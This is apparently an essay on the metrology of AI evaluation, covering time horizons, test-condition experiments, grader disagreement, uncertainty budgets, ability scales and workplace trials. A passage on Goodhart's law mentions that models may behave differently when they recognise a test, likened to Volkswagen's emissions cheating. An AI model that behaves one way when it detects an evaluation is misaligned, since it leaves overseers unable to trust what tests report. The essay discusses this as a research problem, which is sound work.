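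These results suggest that a long horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of ability on work that software can't check. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answers, and METR built the original collection from such tasks because it needed automatic scoring. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

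Kinniment and colleagues also modelled progress with the MCI. Comparing its trend with those of the time horizon, Epoch's index and pretraining loss revealed the disagreement over 2026. However, a second measure from the same organisation is less independent than one from outside, particularly if both use many of the same tasks.

### Does exponential growth mean exponential progress?

If the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, a model whose ability rises by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon. So when a horizon doubles every few months, the appearance of explosive progress may come from the unit.

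Suppose a puzzle has on/off switches and only one combination solves it. A person who tries one combination per second needs about 17 minutes to go through all 1,024 combinations of ten switches, and each additional switch doubles that time. If a model learns to handle one more switch every four months, its horizon will double every four months, even though the number of switches it can handle grows linearly.

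METR's equation has the same structure. It uses the difference between the logarithm of the horizon and the logarithm of the task's length, so each doubling of the horizon adds a constant amount to the model's ability on the logistic scale. With β = 1, horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours give success rates of 33%, 50%, 67% and 80% on a two-hour task, so an eightfold increase in the horizon a little more than doubles the success rate.

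Nguyen and Fithian tested this logarithmic relationship, which METR had assumed. They replaced METR's straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI systems, and estimated its shape from the results on the 228 tasks. Their statistical models predicted held-out results better than METR's did. The curve was almost straight over most of the range, so human time on METR's tasks grows roughly exponentially with difficulty there, if difficulty means how often AI systems fail.

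Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems, so a model could increase its horizon several-fold with only a small improvement. Horizons therefore exaggerate progress even more in this range than they do elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

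The evidence doesn't show that ability grows linearly, because an analyst can replace the ability scale with its exponential and make the same predictions, as with Epoch's index. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty values also come from the AI systems' failures. Showing that ability rises by equal steps would require a measure of difficulty that depends on neither human time nor AI results, such as the number of switches in the puzzle, and nobody has such a measure for software engineering.

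Some tasks also take long only because they have many steps. Correcting 200 files takes a person twice as long as correcting 100, but the individual files are no harder. If a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task grows by one horizon, and doubling the horizon requires halving the rate of mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon is 59 minutes, this assumption implies 80% success at 19 minutes, not far from the 15 minutes on METR's fitted curve. For such tasks, exponential growth in horizons reflects an exponential fall in the error rate, and the comparison with the switches doesn't hold.

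Exponentially growing horizons therefore don't establish that ability grows exponentially. The horizons have still grown exponentially in hours, and for some purposes hours matter more than ability. A software firm that wants to hand over week-long projects cares whether a model can finish them, regardless of the scale used to measure ability. But it would need horizons measured on its own kind of projects, based on how long its own staff take, at a success rate it could accept.

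## Experiments on how much test conditions change the result

A firm that measured horizons on its own projects would still have to choose the test conditions, which include the prompt, the tools, the model's spending limit, the number of attempts and the grader. Experimenters can hold the model fixed, vary these conditions and see how much the score depends on details that a phrase like "the model's programming ability" leaves out. The spread of scores is an estimate of definitional uncertainty, like the spread of thickness readings from the GUM's sheet of material.

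### Two models under varied conditions

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that the international network of AI institutes ran in 2025. Institutes from the UK, Australia and the European Union tested two open models, called Model E and Model F, on hacking puzzles from Intercode, which has 79, and Cybench, which has 40 harder ones. In the standard set-up, a model had ten attempts at each puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Python programs and Bash commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The institutes then changed one condition at a time.

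They tried two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning. Both lowered the average success rate on Intercode:

| Prompt | Model E | Model F | Model E's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 56.5% | 11.0 points |
| Extra reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 6.4 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning with one worked example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 12.0 points |

The drops range from about one to six points. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from the prompts when they analyzed both benchmarks together, so some of the decline may be chance.

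Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, mattered for only one of the two models. As the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, enough to take a score of 65% down to 40%. Model F's score hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already excluded unlikely tokens. (The closing list of findings swaps the two models' names, but the detailed results show the drop for Model E.) In a separate safety test of another model, Korean researchers tried 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference. No single correction for temperature would fit all three models.

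Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. To estimate the effect of lower limits, Seah and colleagues rescored the finished runs, counting a success as a failure if it had used more tokens than a hypothetical limit. With only 125,000 tokens, Model F would have solved more than half of Intercode, and its success rate rose faster than Model E's as the limit increased. A tester with a small budget might therefore have ranked the two models in the opposite order. Rescoring can't show how a model would work if its instructions mentioned the lower limit. Seah and colleagues also warn that more capable models might make better use of extra tokens.

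The institutes next removed either the Python tool or the Bash tools, but left both languages installed on the computer. Success rates fell only slightly, because the models found ways to run one kind of command through the other. Token use changed far more, so success rates alone would understate how much the Python tool matters. Without it, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

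The scoring rule for repeated attempts can make a bigger difference than any of these settings. On 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Those tasks count as solved if one success is enough and as unsolved if all ten attempts must succeed, so the two rules give scores 57 percentage points apart for the same attempts. For Model E the difference is 49 points.

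Mistakes in the test caused some failures. In one Intercode task, the prompt misnamed a file, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files or a blocked internet connection, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Correcting a file name removes an error, but inspecting the test won't reveal which of two sensible prompts is right, because that choice settles part of the definition of what is being measured.

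### Disagreements between graders

The other half of the exercise tested how safely two models acted as agents in tasks involving fraud or private information. Singapore's institute ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other language models graded the results, as did people from the participating institutes. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%.

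A grader's disagreements with people change its overall pass rate only if they lean in one direction. In the Farsi tests on private information, about two-thirds of one grader's disagreements were lenient and one-third strict. If a grader with that pattern disagreed with people on 30 tasks out of 100, it would pass 20 that they failed and fail 10 that they passed, so its pass rate would be ten points higher than theirs.

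Some of the disagreements behind those ten points were about what should count as a pass, so the ten points aren't all AI grader error. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders failed these agents for partly complying, while some AI graders passed them because they hadn't finished the task. The human graders also found some cases hard to judge, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. A better grader can't settle these cases until somebody defines what counts as safe behaviour in the test.

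### Spending as part of the quantity

The experiment with tools showed that two set-ups with similar scores can have very different costs. Cost is also an issue for METR's time horizon, which doesn't fully specify how much the AI may spend on a task. In July 2026, METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, which includes spending in the quantity measured. It applies to problems where any improvement counts, such as making a program run faster.

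Let A(x) be the improvement an AI agent achieves by spending x dollars, and H(x) the improvement people achieve with the same money. The expenditure horizon is the amount x at which

A(x) = H(x).

The agent gives better value than people do up to that amount and worse value beyond it, assuming that it starts well but runs out of ideas sooner than they do.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set prediction error as quickly as possible on specified hardware. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that a further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. If an agent's gains levelled off at 1.3%, people would therefore overtake it once each side had spent about $3,250 (1.3 × $2,500).

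METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each, including the cost of computing for experiments. Two of them made no real progress. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 one of $2,300, but these figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
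| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

With the lowest assumption, GPT-5.5 comes out ahead. The agent software also remains a hidden condition. Experiments made up roughly 70–90% of most runs' costs, and METR thought its software was probably inefficient. It expected better software to reduce costs without changing the horizon much. An expenditure horizon provides information that a fixed-budget score leaves out, but its definition has to specify the optimisation problem, the starting point, the agent software and the price of human labour. It also could not measure an agent that stayed ahead of people at every level of spending.

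### One model in three institutes

When metrologists compare laboratories, a coordinator typically sends one object, such as a steel hardness block, to each in turn. Each laboratory measures it by an agreed procedure and submits a value and an uncertainty before seeing the others' results. The coordinator then checks whether the differences are larger than the stated uncertainties can explain.

The AI institutes' first joint exercise came close to this. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public benchmarks on the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the network was then called, published these scores:

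| Institute | GSM8K, before corrections | GSM8K, after corrections | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

All three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, giving it eight worked examples and asking it to write out its reasoning. Their first results still differed by up to 6.5 points. After sharing their code and transcripts, the teams traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on the length of the reasoning. Once they corrected for these, the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

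SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Here the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for reasoning and spent additional time tuning the prompt, while the other two used basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. If the stated uncertainties are independent, they combine to

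√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 points,

so the difference is about 19 times as large. In a comparison of hardness measurements by an agreed procedure, such a result would suggest that somebody had made a mistake or badly understated an uncertainty. Here both scores may be right, because "performance on SQuAD2.0" does not specify a prompt, and the institutes' stated uncertainties evidently don't include the choice of one. The standard deviation across the three set-ups is 4.7 points, a rough first estimate of the definitional uncertainty.

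The three institutes had exact copies of the model but no procedure as detailed as the definition of the Rockwell C test. The agreement on GSM8K is also weaker evidence than it would be in a formal metrological comparison, because Singapore corrected its score after the teams compared results.

Later exercises involved more countries but did less to test whether institutes could reproduce one another's results. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each institute's role in the three published exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from grading outputs to writing fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. Its contribution may have improved the test, but checking reproducibility requires an institute to run the test itself, preferably with its own staff and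 equipment.

### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists list the sources of doubt about a result in an uncertainty budget. If the sources are independent, they square each standard uncertainty, add the squares and take the square root. These figures for a benchmark score are invented:

| Source | Standard uncertainty | Square | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of questions | 1 point | 1 | 2% |
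| Grading | 2 points | 4 | 10% |
| Surrounding software | 6 points | 36 | 88% |
| **Combined** | **√41 ≈ 6.4 points** | **41** | **100%** |

Using four times as many questions would halve the sampling uncertainty to 0.5 points, but would reduce the total uncertainty only from 6.40 to 6.34 points. Perfect grading alone would reduce the total to 6.1 points. Specifying the software would reduce it to about 2.2 points, but the score would then apply only to the model used with that software.

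A tester would have to find the six points by experiment. One way would be to run the benchmark with ten agent programs that competent testers might use, and take the standard deviation of the scores. The result depends on which programs count as reasonable choices, and one very poor program could increase it considerably. NIST's generalized accuracy has the same difficulty, because it depends on which questions count as similar.

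The difference between two models' scores can be less uncertain than either score. If a change in conditions moves both scores by the same amount, the difference stays the same. In the hacking tests, the prompt with a worked example lowered both models' scores by about five points, so Model E's lead changed by only one point. The prompt with extra reasoning instructions lowered Model E's score by 5.5 points but Model F's by only 0.9, so the lead shrank by 4.6 points. Testers can't assume that the effects will cancel, so those who want to rank models should run all of them under several sets of conditions.

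### Whether the spread is uncertainty at all

Some people would leave the agent software out of the uncertainty budget. They would treat the same model run with two different agent programs as two systems, each with its own measurand. The difference between their scores would then not be an error, just as the difference between a bar's length at 20 °C and at 25 °C is not an error.

In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) treat a benchmark as an instrument and hold that any change to the measurement procedure creates a new instrument. Their main example is WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that people rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 10. They suggest that a rater who has just seen "professor–botanist" might judge "professor–cucumber" differently from one who has just seen "money–laundering". If so, the order of the pairs is part of the instrument. They also criticise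 researchers for comparing AI systems without reporting whether the benchmark can detect differences as small as those claimed.

Different instruments can have the same measurand, as mercury and air thermometers both measure temperature. But Welty and colleagues also draw on the metrological principle that an incompletely defined quantity has no single true value. Perrier goes further and argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose.

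How to treat this variation depends on what the tester claims. If a buyer will use the exact system tested, the choice of software adds no uncertainty, and the buyer can use the 2.2-point figure. A regulator who publishes one score for "the model" should include the full 6.4 points, because companies will run it with many kinds of software. Defining a separate measurand for each set-up makes the claims more precise, but a company with a different set-up still has to work out what the published score means for its own. A steel user can do this with an expansion coefficient, but nobody has an equivalent for prompts or agent programs, and the results for Models E and F suggest that it would differ from model to model.

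Evaluators measure two different quantities and call both capability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends scoring every model the same way but letting the purpose of the test decide whether the prompts should also be the same. Evaluators should keep the prompt constant if they want to know how models respond to it, and tune it to each model if they want to know the best each can do. The guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and reporting results only on questions kept separate. Otherwise the prompt may suit the tuning questions especially well and make the model look better than it is.

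"Best performance" isn't fully defined without a limit on tuning. A team that spends a month on prompts will probably get a higher score than one that spends an afternoon. Under the guidance, evaluators should document each change and its effect, which lets readers see how much effort went into a score but sets no standard amount of effort. The guidance also leaves agents largely to other documents, although agent tests have the most surrounding software to specify. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, the network's members will give agents particular attention in their next work on best practices.

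### Models that adapt to their tests

Unlike measurements of steel bars, AI tests can influence what they measure, and even a complete list of test conditions would not fix this. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that AI tests are part of the system that produces the models, because developers compete on test results and use benchmarks in training. They trace the problem to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they will be assessed, they optimise the measure instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately by writing software that detected an emissions test and altered the car's performance until the test was over. Gasser and colleagues think the risk is greater with AI because a model can adapt to a test without anyone instructing it to. Models may also behave differently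 when they recognise a test.

The uncertainty budget doesn't include this kind of adaptation. A laboratory could reproduce a score exactly, with the same prompt, software and grader, even as the score became steadily worse at predicting anything outside the test. Repeating the same test can't reveal this loss of construct validity.

Gasser and colleagues conclude that every metric eventually decays under enough pressure to optimise it, and that stricter protocols and better benchmarks can only reduce the problem. They overstate part of their argument when they write that models learn from a test while taking it, because a released model's weights normally stay fixed during evaluation. Most adaptation happens when the developer trains the next version. If a tester writes new questions after training has ended and keeps them secret, the model can't have learned from them. But the developer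 may still have trained it on the same style of question, so even with secret questions, the score is better evidence of how well the model answers that kind of question than of its general ability.

Adaptation can also bring real improvement. Refiners blend petrol to reach a required octane number, and drivers benefit as long as the number still predicts knock in their engines. Gasser and colleagues likewise accept that some gains on leaked benchmarks reflected abilities that could transfer to new settings, though the leaks made those gains hard to separate from gains due to familiarity with the questions.

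Their remedies include using several measures that constrain one another and letting every benchmark expire unless someone shows that it still tracks what it should. Reviewers would look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum or benchmark gains without matching gains in use. Metrologists similarly recalibrate instruments at set intervals, but against a standard that doesn't respond to the comparison. A second benchmark of the same kind is a poor substitute for such a standard, because developers may have optimised for both. Gasser and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror had the wrong shape by about two micrometres. The mirror passed its tests before launch because the testing instruments were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective check by an independent method.

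## Prediction studies and field trials of whether narrow tests add up

An independent check of narrow AI tests compares their results with something outside the tests. Some researchers predict how a model will do on questions it has never attempted, then see whether they were right. Others give real work to the model, or to people using it, and measure the outcome.

Adding up narrow test results can give a wrong estimate of how well a model does a whole job, for three reasons. The tests may omit a skill that the job needs. The model may have every skill but fail when a task needs several together, or many steps in a row. Or the setting may change the outcome, for instance because staff trust the model too much or take much longer to check its output than it took to write it.

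### The case for splitting

The set of items a narrow test covers can be described, so a tester can state the uncertainty of the result and another laboratory can repeat the test. A narrow test can also measure what someone needs to know to make a particular decision. A hospital that wants software to summarise referral letters needs the software's error rate on those letters, and a general capability score would be of little use.

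The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, divides AI capability by ability rather than by task in its AI Capability Indicators. It chose abilities because a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, too many for a policymaker to follow, and most of them need several skills that AI may have to different degrees. The indicators use nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, social interaction and creativity. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as the retrieval that Google Search performs, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

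The OECD built the scales with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. It tied them to human abilities partly because those change slowly, so the scales should stay informative as benchmarks are replaced. The scales also let a ministry compare AI with the demands of an occupation without having to interpret test scores.

The OECD's approach ties its ratings less closely to measurement. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity lack formal tests, so the OECD relied on expert judgement for them. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024, so they provide little information about current systems. It calls the indicators a beta version and plans to identify levels that lack adequate tests and develop new tests for them.

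The ratings also describe the state of the art across all of AI, including language models, robots and narrow programs. The rating for language may come from one system and the rating for handling objects from a quite different one, so the nine ratings together do not describe any product that an employer could buy. The OECD notes that abilities shown in narrow applications may be hard to integrate into one general system.

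A scheme written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre does apply to single models. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, asked when a model is general enough to fall under the AI Act's definition. They started from 14 cognitive abilities and, to spare developers work, cut the list to four domains:

- attention and search
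- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

An evaluator scores the model in each domain and combines the four scores into one measure of generality. Burden and colleagues set no pass mark and prescribe no rule for combining, but they compare several, including the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. The choice matters most for uneven models. Take two invented ones:

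| Model | Domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Uneven | 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.25 | 2.83 | 2.29 |

The arithmetic mean lets strength in three domains make up for weakness in the fourth, so the uneven model scores higher. Under the other two means, it scores lower. With a pass mark of 2.9, the uneven model would count as general-purpose only under the arithmetic mean. Choosing a mean involves an assumption about how the domains work together. A harmonic mean is more accurate if most jobs need all four domains, and an arithmetic mean is if most need only one. The four scores aren't enough to determine which is right, so deciding requires studying tasks that draw on several domains.

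### Predicting success from a profile of abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that narrow results can add up. The four people who wrote the Joint Research Centre's framework all took part in this work, and their framework uses the paper's scoring method. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out that testing every task is impossible and that real problems may be harder or easier than a benchmark's problems in the same field. They propose measuring underlying abilities instead, and predicting performance on each new task from what the task demands.

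They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The remaining two cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet, and volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. They also scored how hard each answer is to guess, giving 75% to a multiple-choice question with four options.

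One of their examples is a classic psychology test in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for her marble may rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample and then reached a consensus. The rank correlation between that consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 across the rubrics.

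Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the questions. For each model and rubric, they kept the questions on which no other demand was higher than that rubric's, plotted the success rate against the level of demand and fitted a logistic curve. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. If a benchmark maker repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the percentage would fall below 40, but the ability would stay at 4.3.

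The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, so it avoids Voudouris and colleagues' objection to item response theory. They asked for a relationship between success and demands rated independently of the model's results, and the estimate comes close to that.

A profile can explain a failure as well as predict it. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. The ratings also show that some supposedly narrow tests are broad. A civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on several other abilities, so a model can fail it even if it reasons well.

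Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model to predict its results on individual questions. A random forest combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no checks on the input. The input here was the 18 demands and the guessing figure. They compared this method with two predictors that worked from the question's text. One used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a small Llama model with extra training for this task.

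They tested each predictor on unseen questions from familiar tasks, on whole tasks left out of its training, and on whole benchmarks left out of its training. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the predictor rates a question the model got right above one the model got wrong. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The number in brackets is the calibration error, roughly the average gap in percentage points between predicted and actual success rates. More accurate models count for more in these averages.

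| Questions predicted | General scales | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

The general scales have a higher AUC than the trained Llama model only on unfamiliar material, but they took four seconds to train per model, compared with 300 hours for Llama. On new benchmarks, the general scales still rank three in four pairs of questions correctly, while the word embeddings are no better than guessing. A model's average benchmark score can't rank questions because it gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly.

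This supports splitting, because measuring a model's abilities on one set of benchmarks helps predict how it will do on a benchmark outside that set. Zhou and colleagues also found that six well-chosen scales predicted about as well as the full set, so a useful profile can be short.

But an AUC of 0.75 is only halfway between guessing and perfect prediction, and the drop from familiar tasks to new benchmarks was largest for the reasoning models. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few very hard questions to find the limits of strong models, and that some benchmarks combine demands in ways that the others don't. They expect a more varied collection to bring predictions for new benchmarks up to the level for familiar tasks, but that remains a hypothesis. Today's models are also much stronger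 than o1, so they would need even harder questions.

How much the shortfall matters depends on the user. A firm with 10,000 similar documents to process may only want the overall success rate, and good calibration is enough for that. A firm that wants to send the risky documents to a person needs a high AUC to identify them.

The predictions are also weaker evidence about the scales than Zhou and colleagues suggest by calling them ratio scales. A random forest uses only the order of the levels, so relabelling levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 10 and 100 would not change its predictions. The results are therefore evidence that level 4 demands more than level 2, but not that it demands twice as much.

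The largest limit is that the collection consists of written questions with answers that software can grade. It has no images or robots, few questions that require acting over several turns, and only about 300 that require modelling minds. The *Nature* version keeps the same 15 models and 63 tasks. Later work such as *Scales++* (2025), which uses the scales to pick small subsets of test questions, also uses only benchmarks. A "new benchmark" here is another set of exam questions, so the results don't show whether a profile would predict success at a week-long project.

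### Long chains and combined skills

Volume, the rubric for length, covers one reason a whole task can be harder than its parts. Zhou and colleagues describe an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. Someone who gets each sum right 95% of the time completes the exercise correctly about 60% of the time, although the individual sums are no harder. Zhou and colleagues warn that such exercises make testers underestimate quantitative ability. A client who needs all ten sums, however, cares about the 60%, because one wrong sum makes the work unusable.

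If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and a single error ruins the job, then

chance of success = pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

A benchmark of single steps would show the top two rows as 99% and 99.5%, which looks like a tie. With 1,000 questions per model, the half-point difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. Over 100 steps it grows to 24 points, and 100 attempts per model at the whole job would show it at about 3.5 standard errors. Testing the whole job isn't more efficient, because those attempts contain ten times as many steps, but it shows the difference in a form that matters to the client. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% per step would also hardly move on a test that already looks solved, yet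 it would go from failing most 100-step jobs to completing nine in ten.

Real steps are seldom independent, and departures from independence can push the result either way:

- **Repair.** If a model with 99% reliability notices and fixes nine of every ten mistakes, the effective reliability is 99.9%, and it completes 90% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%. Programs with automatic tests make this easy. An irreversible payment makes it impossible.
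- **Clustering.** Suppose the average is 99%, but the model makes no mistakes on half the jobs and has 98% reliability on the other half. It then completes 57% of jobs, because its mistakes are concentrated in jobs that one mistake would have spoiled anyway.
- **Deterioration.** If reliability is 99% for the first 50 steps and 98% for the next 50, the model completes only 22%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models become less accurate during a long task. To remove the need for planning and knowledge, the researchers gave the models a list of words with number values and told them at each turn which values to look up and add to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on one turn became less accurate as the turns went on. The growing length of the text explained only part of this decline. When the researchers planted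 wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later ones. Larger models were also affected by the planted errors, but models that reasoned before each answer largely were not.

A tester who measured single turns and calculated pⁿ would therefore have overestimated some models and been about right for others. In the study, a change in how models work removed most of this failure, so it isn't permanent. However, the task is artificial, and the later steps of an office project often differ in kind from the earlier ones.

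Skills can also interact within a short task. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues paired school word problems from GSM8K, using the answer to the first problem as a quantity in the second. If a model solves 90% of the first problems and 80% of the second when they are given separately, it should solve 72% of the pairs if the two success rates are independent. Most models scored below the predicted figure, and smaller models and those specialised in mathematics had the largest shortfalls. These models are now old, but the design directly tests whether separate scores predict combined performance. A tester could repeat it with any two skills and measure the interaction as the shortfall from the product of the separate scores.

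### Tests built from whole jobs

Other testers skip the calculation and give models whole pieces of work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering specification. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared each model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be as good as or better than the human's in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

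The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a month after GDPval, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields including architecture, animation and game design. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent at the time, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure the model or agent alone, on work that somebody would pay for. In the same autumn, AI's success rate was about one-half on GDPval and one-fortieth on the Remote Labor Index. Much of this gap is definitional uncertainty. A GDPval task comes with the files and instructions needed to produce one piece of work, and the model succeeds if its work is rated as good as one human's. A Remote Labor Index project may need a set of drawings, a 3D model and a video that are consistent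 with one another, and one unusable file can make the whole project fail. The mix of occupations also differs, with much more visual and audio work in the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

Whole-job tests can give different results from benchmarks because they include long chains of steps, combinations of skills and standards of finish that exam questions leave out. They can reveal failures in these areas without anyone having to name the missing skill. But it is hard to tell from a failed project which ability was lacking, and 240 projects are a small sample of freelance work. Human judges are also slow and expensive.

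Models have improved enormously since those first scores, so the figures are better evidence about the two tests than about current AI. In Hong's trial at Epoch AI, the newest evidence on a whole job, the two models that led Epoch's capability index fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. A model can therefore lead an index that combines dozens of benchmarks and still lack something that one small research organisation needs. The trial covered a single employer, and an office with more routine work might have found the models good enough.

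### Trials with people at work

Even a whole-job test leaves out the colleague who asks the model for help, corrects it or ignores it. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include two NPL scientists, describes this as perhaps the greatest weakness of benchmarks. The paper sorts evaluation methods by the questions each can answer. A benchmark can show how often a system gives the most accurate answer. Testing with users can show whether they find its summaries valuable. Finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work requires programme evaluation, which governments use to test whether a training scheme or health campaign had an effect.

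Their position paper reports no experiment. It argues that longer benchmarks won't help because most benchmarks score a single question and answer, so the data don't include people's reactions. They recommend combining field tests of regular use with red teaming, after evaluators and the people affected have agreed on what problem the system is meant to solve and what would happen without it.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind with software developers in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Those tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they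 believed that it had cut it by 20%.

METR's trial measured how long developers took when working with a model in their usual surroundings, while benchmarks of the period measured the share of problems a model solved alone. The two results could both be right, because a model that solves half of all programming problems saves no time for a developer who could have solved them quickly, and who now has to write prompts, wait, and review code that doesn't follow the project's unwritten rules. The developers in the trial knew their projects unusually well, which left less for the tools to add. Contractors new to the same code might have benefited from them.

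In a survey, the developers would have reported a gain of a fifth, when their measured times showed a loss of a fifth. An error that large is a reason to be cautious about evidence that is easier to collect than timed work.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, and published its estimates in February 2026. Ten developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The change from the first trial suggests that better tools turned a slowdown into a speedup, although both intervals include zero.

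METR considered these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. This can greatly lower the estimate. Suppose a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI saves 50% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks on which AI saves nothing, the trial will find no saving, although the average across all the tasks is 25%.

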